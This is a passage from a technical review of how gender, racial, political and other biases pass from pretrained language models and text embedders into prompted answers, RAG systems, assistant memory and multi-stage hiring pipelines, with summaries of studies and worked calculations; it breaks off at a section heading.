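Like those of Steed and colleagues, these correlations measure the pattern of the biases, not their size. An earlier version of the work, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024), shows that the correlation changes little even under extreme instructions. Llama 3 8B's average bias was 25.8 per cent when it was asked to promote gender equality and 32.8 per cent when it was asked for the option that "embraces misogyny and gender bias", but the correlations with intrinsic bias were 0.96 and 0.97 respectively.

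The choice of occupations also pushes the correlation up, because WinoBias has 20 male-dominated and 20 female-dominated ones. Suppose these two groups have average selection biases of 40 and −40 points at both stages, and individual occupations vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of 10. Even if this variation at one stage had nothing to do with the variation at the other, the correlation would be

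40² / (40² + 10²) = 0.94

A correlation of 0.94 is therefore good evidence that male stereotypes stayed male and female ones stayed female, but it is not evidence that the model's bias for "nurse" relative to "librarian" stayed the same.

Sivakumar and colleagues used one metric at both stages because they suspected that mismatched metrics had hidden bias transfer in earlier research. That concern is reasonable, but reusing the metric and the sentences also makes agreement more likely, since any peculiarity of the sentences affects both measurements. The intrinsic test is also close to being another prompt to a model with the same weights. Steed and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.43 for biographies, but they used a different model, task and pair of measures, so the difference between the two results cannot be attributed to prompting alone.

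Sivakumar and colleagues say they make no causal claim. A causal test would weaken an association inside the model and check whether the prompted answers also changed. They did the first part with Mistral, replacing the outputs of its ten most biased attention heads (components that determine which words influence each other) with their average values. Intrinsic bias fell from 34.1 to 27.0 per cent, but they do not report the effect on prompted answers.

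### Age, religion and nationality

To study other characteristics, Sivakumar and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on BBQ-lite, a version of the BBQ question-answering benchmark, using only questions that contain enough information for an answer. Here they replaced selection bias with a score based on how often the model names a group in answer to negative questions, as a share of all the times it names that group. A score of 0.5 indicates no bias. The correlations between intrinsic and prompted scores were:

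| Category | Zero-shot | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Age | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Physical appearance | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Religion | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Nationality | 0.42 | 0.66 |

The correlation for age is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks. Sivakumar and colleagues calculated each correlation across the groups in a category and five random seeds, and age has only two groups, old and non-old. If the two groups' scores differ clearly and vary little between seeds, the correlation will be close to 1 whenever the same group scores higher at both stages. The table also includes only categories with statistically significant results, so transfer may be weaker or less consistent in the others.

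### Instruction tuning

The four models in the main experiment had already gone through instruction tuning, or further training on requests and suitable responses, so their "intrinsic" bias could have come from that stage rather than from pre-training. To check this, Sivakumar and colleagues also tested the base versions of Mistral and Falcon. Average intrinsic bias fell from 40.9 to 34.1 per cent after instruction tuning in Mistral, and from 30.9 to 29.5 per cent in Falcon. The correlations between each model's two versions were 0.99 and 0.98. Prompting the base versions also preserved the pattern of bias, with correlations of at least 0.96.

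*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) supports this result with another method. It examined over 780 saved versions of language models from different points in training. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotyped sentences rose most sharply in the first 7 per cent of pre-training and then stayed roughly level, including during instruction tuning.

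Yahia and colleagues then tested whether tuned models still rely on the internal representations formed in pre-training. They first measured how strongly a model preferred a stereotyped sentence to its opposite. Next, they added noise to the vector of the word for the group, which disrupted the preference. Finally, they restored the undisturbed values at one point in the network and calculated how much of the preference returned:

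share recovered = (restored − disrupted) / (original − disrupted)

One study compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Copying internal values from the base model into the tuned one, or the reverse, restored about as much of the preference as using the model's own values. This is causal evidence that instruction tuning leaves the representations largely intact, but it covers only sentence probabilities, not answers to prompts.

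Instruction tuning can still shift the overall level of bias. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked four successive versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 to write stories about workers in 15 occupations without specifying gender. The odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after training on example responses, 2.77 times after training on preferences and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. Carpenters and mechanics remained the least likely to be women. The first increase may be partly due to a difference in prompts, because the base model cannot follow instructions and had to be given the opening of a story to complete.

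### Examples and step-by-step reasoning

Examples in a prompt resemble a tiny set of task data, so they might correct a bias. Sivakumar and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B up to 100 examples of pronoun questions. Its average bias was 27.8 per cent with no examples and 30.6 per cent with 100 stereotypical ones. It fell to 20.6 per cent with anti-stereotypical examples and 18.3 per cent with a mixture. The best result, 15.1 per cent, came from anti-stereotypical examples that included the most biased occupations more often. For some occupations, such as "carpenter", the association reversed where grammar determined the answer. Bias in the answers still had a correlation of 0.91 with intrinsic bias.

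The mixture also lowered accuracy from 94.9 to 83.1 per cent. About a third of its examples had "Unknown" as the correct answer, which may have led the model to give that answer too often.

Asking the model to reason step by step before answering did not reduce bias. In Sivakumar and colleagues' results, this prompt averaged 34.4 per cent, higher than the 27.8 per cent for the zero-shot prompt, although they write that it reduced bias compared with other prompts. The correlation was 0.98.

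Models trained to reason make few stereotyped errors on BBQ. In *BiasTrace* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026), versions of Qwen3 and GPT-OSS gave wrong answers to only 0.16 to 2.28 per cent of the ambiguous questions. Between 48 and 83 per cent of these errors matched the stereotype, compared with the 50 per cent expected from choosing at random between the two people. In the Qwen3 models' written reasoning, the strongest warning sign was "overthinking", such as repeatedly returning to the same options.

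Bias in a model's written reasoning only partly predicts bias in its answer. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, compared the two in five models and found correlations below 0.6 in most cases. The decisions therefore still need checking even when the reasoning seems unobjectionable.

### Prompts that ask for fairness

Sivakumar and colleagues tried several kinds of debiasing prompt on WinoBias. The simplest asks the model to be fair. A "causality-based" prompt first replaces certain words with neutral placeholders, then asks again with the original words. A third kind begins with false statements that contradict stereotypes, such as "all drummers are women". The table gives the average bias, with the correlation with intrinsic bias in brackets:

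| Prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Falcon 40B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 27.8% (0.98) | 9.9% (0.94) | 28.2% (0.97) | 27.8% (0.98) |
| Request for fairness | 25.8% (0.96) | 11.8% (0.94) | 29.7% (0.98) | 27.1% (0.98) |
| Causality-based | 5.7% (0.69) | 6.0% (0.88) | 18.0% (0.93) | 16.4% (0.95) |
| Anti-stereotypes | 18.1% (−0.62) | 29.0% (−0.80) | 15.5% (0.87) | 15.9% (−0.56) |

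Requests for fairness had little effect and made two of the four models slightly more biased. The causality-based prompt reduced bias in all four, but Sivakumar and colleagues count it as breaking strong transfer only in Llama 3 8B, where the correlation fell below 0.7. By that standard it failed in Falcon, even though it cut average bias by more than a third. In Llama 3 70B, anti-stereotypes eliminated the positive correlation but nearly tripled the bias, because the model now favoured the reverse of each stereotype. A developer who wants fairer decisions should aim for a low selection bias, not just a low correlation.

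Xu, He and colleagues (2025), in *BiasFreeBench*, are more optimistic about prompting. They compared four prompting methods with four training methods on ambiguous BBQ questions, and prompting had the better average score in all six models tested with both. For Qwen3, 80.8 per cent of responses counted as free of bias with prompting, 44.5 per cent with training and 50.3 per cent with neither. Telling the model to reason step by step and avoid bias was among the best methods. But the score counts any "unknown" answer as free of bias, so a prompt can raise the score by making the model more cautious.

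Such caution can cause errors on answerable questions. Ramineni and colleagues told Qwen3-14B to rely only on the context and watch for bias. Its error rate on ambiguous questions fell from 1.30 to 0.16 per cent, but on answerable questions it rose from 11.06 to 29.15 per cent, mostly because the model answered "unknown" unnecessarily.

### Models that decline to answer

A model that declines to answer may still hold the association, and BBQ's score does not detect this. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) reports cases in which the score was near zero but the answer probabilities consistently favoured the stereotype. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), when models had a neutral option but did not choose it, their preferences closely resembled those they showed without that option.

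Whether a model declines to answer can also depend on how explicitly a question identifies a group. In an example from *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer when the question stated a person's religion or used a typical name, but gave the stereotyped answer when only a cultural attribute hinted that the person was Muslim. A developer who tests only explicit group labels could miss this.

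### Associations that do not reach the decision

An association that a prompt can bring out does not necessarily affect every decision. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight recent models with Chilean surnames, some of which are associated with the upper class. In the association test, each model divided 100 probability points between outcomes such as attending a more or less prestigious university. In the decision test, it scored synthetic applicants for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid. The applicants' qualifications stayed the same while their surnames changed.

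| Model | Elite minus common surnames: association (probability points) | Elite minus common surnames: decision (score points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −1.37 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 0.15 |

For five of the eight models, the effect on decisions was within 0.10 standard deviations of zero, a criterion that Abdullah X had set in advance. Llama 4 Maverick had one of the weakest associations but the only decision effect with a p-value below 0.05. GPT-5.4 Mini had a strong association in the forced test but never inferred status from a surname when it was allowed to decline.

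Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision effect was 0.20. With so few models, the estimate is very imprecise, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. Abdullah X's correlation shows whether models with stronger associations make more biased decisions, whereas Sivakumar and colleagues' shows whether one model keeps the same pattern across occupations.

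The amount of relevant evidence in the prompt probably explains part of the difference too. Abdullah X's applicants had qualifications that the models could use instead of the surname. In Sivakumar and colleagues' experiments, bias was also much smaller when grammar determined the answer than when the model had little besides the stereotype to rely on.

Relevant evidence does not always prevent bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks tested language models on hiring decisions. Simple anti-bias prompts, which had seemed to eliminate bias in earlier controlled tests, failed when the hiring scenarios included realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 per cent between racial or gender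 groups.

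## From a text embedder through retrieval to an answer

In the hiring tests above, researchers chose what the prompt contained. In a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system, an embedder determines much of the prompt by selecting the documents given to the language model. Developers often use the embedder as is, without training a classifier on its vectors, so there are no task labels from which the system could learn to ignore an association.

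### From similarity to an answer

The language model answers from the k documents whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the question's vector. Only the ranking matters, so a tiny difference in similarity can decide what the model reads. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, give the example of the question "Who is a famous singer?", for which an embedder might retrieve a document about Michael Jackson or one about Whitney Houston. Suppose the similarity based on subject alone is 0.81 for Houston and 0.80 for Jackson. If the question's vector leans slightly towards men, gender might add 0.01 for Jackson and subtract 0.01 for Houston. Jackson then scores 0.81 and Houston 0.80, so a system that retrieves one document gives the model only the Jackson document. The same lean could decide the result whenever a document about a man and one about a woman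 score almost equally.

### One scale for the embedder, the model and the system

Kim and colleagues measured bias in the same way at each stage. In the gender task, a document or answer scores 1 if it concerns women only, −1 if it concerns men only, and 0 if it concerns both or neither. The average of these scores is the bias. They calculated three such averages:

- E, the embedder's bias, uses the top document retrieved for each question. It also reflects the collection, since an embedder can only retrieve what is there.
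- L, the language model's bias, uses answers that the model gives without a document.
- R, the system's bias, uses answers that the model gives with the retrieved document.

The gender test had 145 questions that either a man or a woman could correctly answer, such as "Who is a famous athlete known for breaking multiple records?" The political test had 200 questions, each with a liberal and a conservative statement to choose from. A negative political score indicates a liberal leaning. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini classified the documents. It agreed with human judges on the leaning of 60 per cent of political texts, while the judges agreed with each other on 64 per cent, so the embedder's political scores are rather uncertain.

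The original embedder, GTE-base, had a bias of −0.25 for gender and −0.43 for politics. The six language models produced these results:

| Language model | Gender, no document (L) | Gender, with document (R) | Politics, no document (L) | Politics, with document (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.52 | −0.62 | −0.85 | −0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.61 | −0.56 | −0.89 | −0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.57 | −0.64 | −0.81 | −0.47 |
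| Gemma 2 9B | −0.53 | −0.51 | −0.14 | −0.25 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.51 | −0.52 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.67 | −0.66 | −0.81 | −0.52 |

If every answer names one man or one woman, a bias of −0.52 means that 76 per cent of the answers name a man, and −0.62 means 81 per cent. In three of the six systems tested for gender bias, the bias was stronger than in either the embedder or the language model. In every system tested for political bias, the bias fell between those of the embedder and the language model. Knowing the biases of both components was therefore not enough to predict whether retrieval would increase or reduce the bias.

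### 120 embedders and a straight line

To isolate the embedder's contribution, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned 120 versions of GTE-base, 60 for each task. They used contrastive training, with documents about women or with conservative views as matches and documents about men or with liberal views as non-matches. Some versions retrained only the last one to four layers. Others retrained the whole embedder, and most of these then mixed the new weights with the original ones:

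θ = (1 − λ) θ(original) + λ θ(fine-tuned)

A small λ keeps the embedder close to the original. The researchers chose 20 embedders per task, spread evenly across the range of bias, and connected each to all six language models, which produced 240 systems. For each language model and task, the system's bias rose roughly in a straight line with the embedder's:

R = s · E + L + ε

The slope s measures how sensitive the system's bias is to the embedder's bias. When s is 1, a change in the embedder's bias changes the system's bias by the same amount, and when s is 0, it has no effect. The term ε covers other effects of adding a document, such as those due to its quality and relevance.

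Two published points are enough for a rough reconstruction of the gender line for Llama 8B. With the original embedder, E is −0.25 and R is −0.62. Kim and colleagues also report that R reaches zero when E is 0.38. The slope is therefore

s = (0 + 0.62) / (0.38 + 0.25) = 0.98

With L at −0.52, the remaining term is

ε = R − s · E − L = −0.62 + 0.25 + 0.52 = 0.15

These values of s and ε are reconstructed from rounded figures; Kim and colleagues do not report them. The same method gives a slope of about 1.1 for Llama 405B, which is slightly more than one-to-one and suggests that the original embedder does not lie exactly on the fitted line.

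### Why a neutral embedder is not enough

If E is zero, the reconstructed equation for Llama 8B gives a system bias of −0.52 + 0.15 = −0.37, so more than two thirds of the answers would still be men.

Suppose, for example, that an embedder retrieves documents about women for 30 of 100 questions, documents about men for another 30, and documents that name nobody for the other 40. Its bias is zero. The language model names the person in the document whenever there is one. For the other 40 questions, it relies on its own associations and names 30 men and 10 women, a bias of −0.5. The whole system therefore names 60 men and 40 women, a bias of −0.2. To balance the answers, the embedder would have to retrieve 40 documents about women and 20 about men, a bias of 0.2 toward women.

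In this example ε is 0.3, because the model's own bias of −0.5 affects only the questions that the documents leave open. This may be why ε is positive in the reconstruction for Llama 8B. It is even larger in politics, where the same method gives Llama 8B a slope of about 0.60 and an ε of about 0.61. The prompts probably explain part of that, because the political prompt included an instruction to choose the best answer based on the context, but only when there was a document. Treating ε as random noise that averages out would therefore be a mistake.

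### Reverse-biasing the embedder

Kim and colleagues conclude that a developer should usually give the embedder a bias opposite to the language model's. For gender, this balanced the answers of all six language models, including Llama 405B, which has several thousand times as many parameters as the embedder. Training each embedder took less than two hours on one graphics processor.

Retrieval quality fell only slightly. On a set of standard search tests, the original embedder scored 0.526 for the relevance of its top result. The embedders that balanced the gender answers scored between 0.519 and 0.528, and those that balanced the political answers scored between 0.481 and 0.526. However, many of these tests cover subjects such as medicine, science and finance, so they might not reveal worse results for questions about people.

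Two simpler methods worked less well. One strengthened the part of each question's vector that points towards the word "female". This changed the bias, but the relevance score fell to about 0.42 or lower. The other chose at random from the top three or eight documents, with more similar documents more likely to be chosen. It made no noticeable difference to the bias because most of those documents leaned the same way.

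A reverse-biased embedder suits only a particular combination of model and task. In politics, the embedder bias that produced balanced answers was 0.04 for Llama 405B, 0.40 for Llama 8B and 0.53 for Mistral. By the reconstructed line, pairing Llama 405B with the embedder meant for Mistral would give the system a conservative bias of about 0.5, as strong as its original liberal bias. None of the embedders could balance the political answers of another model, Qwen 2 7B, because it had a strong bias and low sensitivity. Kim and colleagues offer no way to choose the right embedder without testing it on a similar model and similar questions.

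The relation held with a second embedder and with other document collections. When the researchers varied the share of documents about each group in a small collection, the system's bias again changed linearly for the original embedder and the balancing one, but not for one they had fine-tuned very heavily.

The experiments compared only two opposing groups at a time, used only one retrieved document per question, and tested gender and politics separately. Sensitivity differed between tasks and might change with the wording of the prompt. A score of zero is a limited goal, because a system could reach it by naming only women as novelists and only men as physicists.

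### Several documents and reranking

Most RAG systems retrieve more than one document. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extended the equation by giving each position in the list its own weight:

R = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + wₖEₖ + L + ε

A reranker, which reorders or replaces search results, controlled the documents without retraining the embedder. For each question, it had a separate list of relevant documents for each of the two groups. If it fills a position in the results from the first group's list with probability m, the expected bias at that position is 2m − 1.

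Suppose the weights for two documents are 0.6 and 0.3, and L + ε is −0.18. With balanced documents, the system has a bias of −0.18. Raising the first document's bias to 0.3 cancels this, because 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The reranker would then choose the first group 65 per cent of the time at that position. Using the second position instead would require a bias of 0.6, which means choosing the first group 80 per cent of the time there.

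Zhao and colleagues tested four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on gender and politics, using two, three or five documents. They estimated the weights from some combinations of documents and used them to predict the bias for others. The predictions were good in 17 of the 24 settings. For politics, the equation explained 90 to 99 per cent of the variation in bias. It did worst for Gemma with five documents on the gender questions, explaining only 40 per cent. On the gender questions, Llama gave more weight to the first documents and Qwen to later ones. Some positions had negative weights, so placing a document about a woman there made the system slightly more likely to choose a man.

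Before any correction, retrieval had opposite effects on the two kinds of bias:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Gender bias | Political bias |
|---|---|---|
| Document collection | −0.49 | 0.00 |
| Top retrieved document | −0.80 | −0.12 |
| Model without documents | −0.07 | −0.72 |
| System with one document | −0.80 | −0.30 |
| System with five documents | −0.66 | −0.25 |

The gender questions asked the model to choose between two historical figures, such as Plato and Susanne Langer for philosophy. Llama was nearly balanced without documents, but when given one document, its bias matched the embedder's. The embedder was considerably more biased than the document collection, so the shortage of documents about women explains only part of its bias. On political questions, more balanced documents weakened the model's own liberal leaning.

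Retrieval also made the models answer more often. Mistral declined every gender question without a document but only 0.9 per cent when given one, and its bias went from zero to −0.78. Testing the language model alone would have suggested that it had no gender bias on this task.

Zhao and colleagues then used the estimated weights to choose the most relevant documents that kept the predicted bias between −0.1 and 0.1. The measured bias fell within this range in eight of the 12 political settings and nine of the 12 gender settings. With two documents, Llama's gender bias went from −0.80 to 0.02, but relevance fell to 0.89 on a scale where 1 is the best possible selection from the 20 candidates and 0 is the worst. The method hardly changed Gemma's political bias. The method also requires someone to label the documents by group, which is easier for biographies than for most text.

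Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, found that retrieval reduced bias overall in tests covering more than 13 types of bias and several models and document collections. Asking the model to reason step by step improved accuracy but increased bias. The reduction from retrieval is compatible with the results of Kim and Zhao and their colleagues, since documents can weaken a model's associations as well as strengthen them. It suggests that adding retrieval doesn't always make a system less fair.

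### Small changes to the query

A substitution test can check retrieval separately from the final answer. In *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Oliveira, Silva and Fontão (2025) added each of 21 descriptions of race, gender, sexual orientation or age to 100 texts, giving 2,100 pairs of original and altered texts. The system classified the sentiment of each text, and the added description should not have changed the result. For each text, a small embedder retrieved four passages from about 140,000 online comments that human annotators had labelled as toxic or harmless.

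The number of toxic comments among the four passages changed in 599 pairs (28.5 per cent). The final sentiment label changed in 18.0 per cent of the pairs with Mistral 7B, 30.2 per cent with Llama 3.2 3B and 33.0 per cent with Nemotron 8B. Descriptions of race accounted for 47 per cent of the changes at retrieval and 47 to 50 per cent of those in the final labels. Sexual orientation came next at both stages, followed by gender and age.

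Oliveira and colleagues take this matching order as strong evidence that retrieval is the main cause of the changed labels, but retrieval and labels did not always change together. Mistral's label changed in only 377 pairs, so at least 222 of the 599 changes in retrieval did not change its label. Nemotron's label changed in 693 pairs, at least 94 of which had the same number of retrieved toxic comments as before. The language models could also have responded directly to the added descriptions, which would produce the same order. Running the models without retrieval, or with the original passages and the altered text, would separate these explanations.

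The study also lacks a comparison with neutral additions such as "a tall person" or "a person from the suburbs". An embedder is supposed to respond to the words in a query, so almost any addition could change which four comments are closest. The 28.5 per cent therefore measures instability, and only the excess over what neutral words cause would indicate a special sensitivity to demographic groups. Each category's share also depends on how many of the 21 descriptions it contains.

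Oliveira and colleagues propose a Retriever Robustness Score for routine monitoring. The score is the average distance between the two sets of retrieved passages plus the proportion of toxicity labels that differ between them. They recommend a warning threshold of 1.3089, which they describe as the upper quartile for pairs whose sentiment label stayed the same. But they report the same upper quartile for all 2,100 pairs, so the threshold probably does not distinguish stable answers from unstable ones.

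### An assistant's long-term memory

Some assistants save past conversations and retrieve relevant parts later. This is RAG, except that the user and the assistant write the documents as they talk. A prejudiced remark in one conversation can therefore become context for a later decision.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, simulated conversations using six language models and three memory systems (Mem0, LangMem and Letta). Each conversation had 100 turns based on ordinary exam questions. Another model rewrote up to 30 per cent of the questions to include a subtle prejudice, such as the user blaming a setback on a particular group. The rewritten questions could still be answered normally.

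Every 20 turns, Ma and colleagues tested the assistant on decisions such as predicting salaries or judging creditworthiness. The people in each scenario differed only in one characteristic, such as race, age or religion. The assistant could use its memory during these tests but did not save the tests to it. The researchers calculated each group's average score, from 0 to 100, and then the standard deviation of those averages, which they call Generalized Bias Variance. If three groups average 70, 74 and 78, for example, the result is 3.3.

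With prejudice in 30 per cent of the questions, the increase after 80 turns depended on both the model and the memory system:

| Model and memory system | No correction | Tagging by DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Mem0 | +5.65 | +2.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, LangMem | +2.31 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Letta | +1.72 | +0.98 |
| Claude Haiku 3, Mem0 | +0.72 | +0.35 |
| Claude Haiku 3, LangMem | +2.43 | +1.10 |
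| Claude Haiku 3, Letta | +0.23 | +0.12 |

In tagging, a separate model checks memories for prejudice and attaches a warning before the assistant uses them. Tagging cut the increase by 43 to 55 per cent when DeepSeek-V3.1 was the checker. When the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B was the checker, the increase for DeepSeek with Mem0 rose to 6.25. A fixed instruction to ignore biased history helped less, cutting the increase for DeepSeek with LangMem by only 4 per cent.

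When Ma and colleagues injected prejudice about one characteristic, bias in decisions about others increased in 70 per cent of the comparisons. Prejudice about age was an exception and often reduced the other biases. They suggest that the stories about age emphasised efficiency, which made the models less sensitive to characteristics such as religion and nationality.

The study shows that memory can carry a prejudice from one conversation to another, but not how often this happens with real users, few of whom would put a prejudice into nearly a third of their requests.

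### Retrieval with images

Encoders that place images and text in the same vector space also allow retrieval without further training. In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) tested two CLIP models and BLIP-2. In one experiment, they measured how much closer the vector for a photograph of a face was to 25 very positive words than to 25 very negative ones. They then retrieved the 500 words closest to the photograph, out of about 20,000, and calculated their average positivity. Across 114 analyses of this general kind, the average Spearman correlation between the two measures was 0.83.

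This is much stronger than most of the correlations for trained classifiers and supports the idea that associations carry over more directly when there is no training on task data. But some agreement is almost inevitable, because both measures use the same vectors and the same cosine similarities. Also, 42 of the 114 analyses were baselines that tested whether, for example, positive images retrieve positive words. The correlations compare images or texts within a group, so they do not measure the size of the gaps between groups. Ghate and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not fully establish causality.

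### Ranking résumés

When an employer uses retrieval to find applicants, the job description serves as the query and the résumés as the documents. The résumés closest to the description form the shortlist. Suppose the shortlist has ten places, and the tenth and eleventh applicants have similarities of 0.742 and 0.740. A name that lowers the tenth applicant's similarity by 0.003 would then drop that person from the shortlist.

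Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, simulated this kind of selection with a group of large text embedders. They used a résumé audit, which compares how a system treats applications that signal different genders or races. Their summary for the Brookings Institution, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), reports significant gender and racial discrimination in some of the systems, especially against Black men. The audit is more direct evidence about selection than an association test on an embedder, because its outcome is a place on a shortlist. It is still a simulation, and an employer's results would depend on the embedder, the applicants and the length of the shortlist.

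Training an embedder for recruitment can introduce further bias. *ConFit v2* (2025) describes a system that learns from past decisions to match résumés with jobs. Its developers normally removed gender from the résumés. When they put it back into the training data, the gender gap in the rankings widened by about 10 per cent in the basic version, although only about 15 per cent of the résumés stated a gender. The gap widened by about 6 per cent in a version trained on harder examples of unsuitable matches, perhaps because gender was less useful for telling these from suitable ones. The developers attribute the gap mainly to the training data, in which 72 per cent of the résumés came from men.

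Removing explicit signs of gender is therefore a sensible first step, but Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys found that the nine embeddings they tested still encoded gender afterwards. They also used adversarial training to suppress gender in the scoring model. This improved fairness mainly for biographies that still contained names and pronouns, so they recommend using it in addition to cleaning the text rather than instead of it. Adversarial training also requires a trained model between the embedder and the ranking, which a system that ranks by cosine similarity alone does not have.

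Results for embedders may not apply to language models that read and rate résumés. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 13 such models. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.9 percentage points and was the only model to favour white applicants. Ten models favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points, and the other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, showed no significant gender gap.

Comparing men with women can also miss an effect that both share. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) included résumés without names as a control. Adding a name, whether male or female, lowered one Gemini model's rating of an underqualified applicant and raised a Claude model's rating of a well-qualified one. An employer who combines an embedder with a language model would need to audit both, since the language model can rate only the applicants whom the embedder has shortlisted.

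## How disparities combine across stages and how to trace them

An audit that looks at one stage of a pipeline can miss a disparity that becomes serious only in combination with another stage. Suppose an employer uses an embedder to shortlist applicants and a classifier to decide which of them get an interview, with these invented results:

| | Group A | Group B | Ratio of B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
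| Applicants who reach the shortlist | 40% | 32% | 0.80 |
| Shortlisted applicants who pass the classifier | 50% | 45% | 0.90 |
| All applicants who get an interview | 20% | 14.4% | 0.72 |

The four-fifths rule, a common benchmark, treats a selection rate below 80 per cent of the most successful group's rate as a sign of adverse impact. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, traces it to 1978 American guidelines on employee selection and considers it a rule of thumb, not a legal verdict. Both stages meet the benchmark, but the process as a whole does not.

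Each group's final rate is the product of its rates at the two stages, so the ratios also multiply, and 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. Three stages with a ratio of 0.90 each would give 0.73. New York City's Local Law 144 requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools but not of the process around them. If the retriever and the classifier came from different vendors, each vendor could therefore report a passing ratio even though the combined ratio is 0.72.

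### Fair stages that do not add up

*Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) shows that pass-rate ratios multiply in the same way under equal opportunity, which compares only qualified people. If qualified members of a minority pass the first stage at least 1 + ε times as often as qualified members of the majority, and the second at least 1 + δ times as often, they pass both at least (1 + ε)(1 + δ) times as often.

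The rule works only if both stages define "qualified" the same way, and they often don't. Suppose each group has 100 people who would do the job well, but only 90 of them in group A and 60 in group B have a good CV. If the first stage passes everyone with a good CV and the second hires every suitable person who reaches it, each stage has a true positive rate of 100 per cent by its own standard. Yet the employer hires 90 suitable people from group A and 60 from group B.

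Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, studied the problem mainly for individual fairness, which requires similar people to have similar chances. If p(u) and p(v) are two people's chances and D(u, v) measures how much they differ in ways relevant to the task, the condition is

|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v)

Suppose a stage is fair to two applicants if their chances of passing it differ by at most D, which is 0.10 for this pair. Two independent stages each pass one applicant with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.8, so each stage is fair. But the applicants' chances of passing both stages are 0.81 and 0.64, and the difference of 0.17 exceeds D.

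Group metrics can also be confusing. In an example from Dwork and Ilvento, everyone in group B has a 75 per cent chance of acceptance, while half of group A has a 100 per cent chance and the other half 50 per cent, so the groups' average rates are equal. If people apply twice and need only one acceptance, 93.75 per cent of group B succeed and 87.5 per cent of group A. If they need both, as in a pipeline, the order reverses, with 56.25 per cent for B and 62.5 per cent for A. An auditor who tested the second stage on all applicants would find equal acceptance rates, but among those who pass the first stage, the second accepts 75 per cent of group B and 83 per cent of group A. Each group's overall rate is its first-stage rate multiplied by its second-stage rate among those who passed the first.

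Dwork and Ilvento also show that unfair parts can make a fair system, so testing components separately settles nothing in either direction.

### When a later stage cancels a disparity

In the opening example, the classifier would cancel the retriever's disparity exactly if it passed 62.5 per cent of group B's shortlisted applicants, because 32 per cent of applicants times 0.625 is 20 per cent. Bower and colleagues give a similar case with 90 majority and 10 minority applicants. The first stage interviews 15 majority and 5 minority applicants, so it favours the minority by a factor of three. The second stage favours the majority by the same factor, and the expected hires are 1.8 majority and 0.2 minority applicants, or 2 per cent of each group.

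A later stage can also cancel an earlier disparity without any deliberate correction. Suppose the first stage admits men who score above 60 and women who score above 65, and the second admits anyone above 70 on the same score. The first stage's double standard then doesn't affect who passes both stages. If the second threshold were 62, women who scored between 62 and 65 would be rejected while men with the same scores passed.

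Real stages do not use identical scores, so cancellation is usually partial. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) examines the reverse case, in which an algorithm shortlists equal numbers of men and women from an applicant pool with more men. This requires a lower threshold for women. If the hiring manager's judgements correlate with the algorithm's, the shortlisted women will on average seem weaker to the manager, who will choose fewer women than men even without any bias against women.

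Parasurama and Ipeirotis estimated the correlation between the screening algorithm's and the hiring manager's assessments from nearly 800,000 applications to eight American technology firms, and found an average of 0.43. In simulations of jobs with fewer female than male applicants, women made up 31 per cent of applicants, 50 per cent of the shortlist and 41 per cent of the finalists. Women were about 2.2 times as likely as men to reach the shortlist but, once on it, about 0.7 times as likely to become finalists. In engineering and technical jobs, women made up 36 per cent of the finalists. Parasurama and Ipeirotis recommend a screening algorithm that predicts performance well but relies on different evidence than the manager does.

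A later stage can only choose from the people it receives. If the retriever shortlisted 15 per cent of group B, group B's final rate would fall short of group A's 20 per cent even if the classifier accepted everyone shortlisted from group B. Bower and colleagues therefore stress the importance of getting the first stage right.

### How thresholds enlarge small differences

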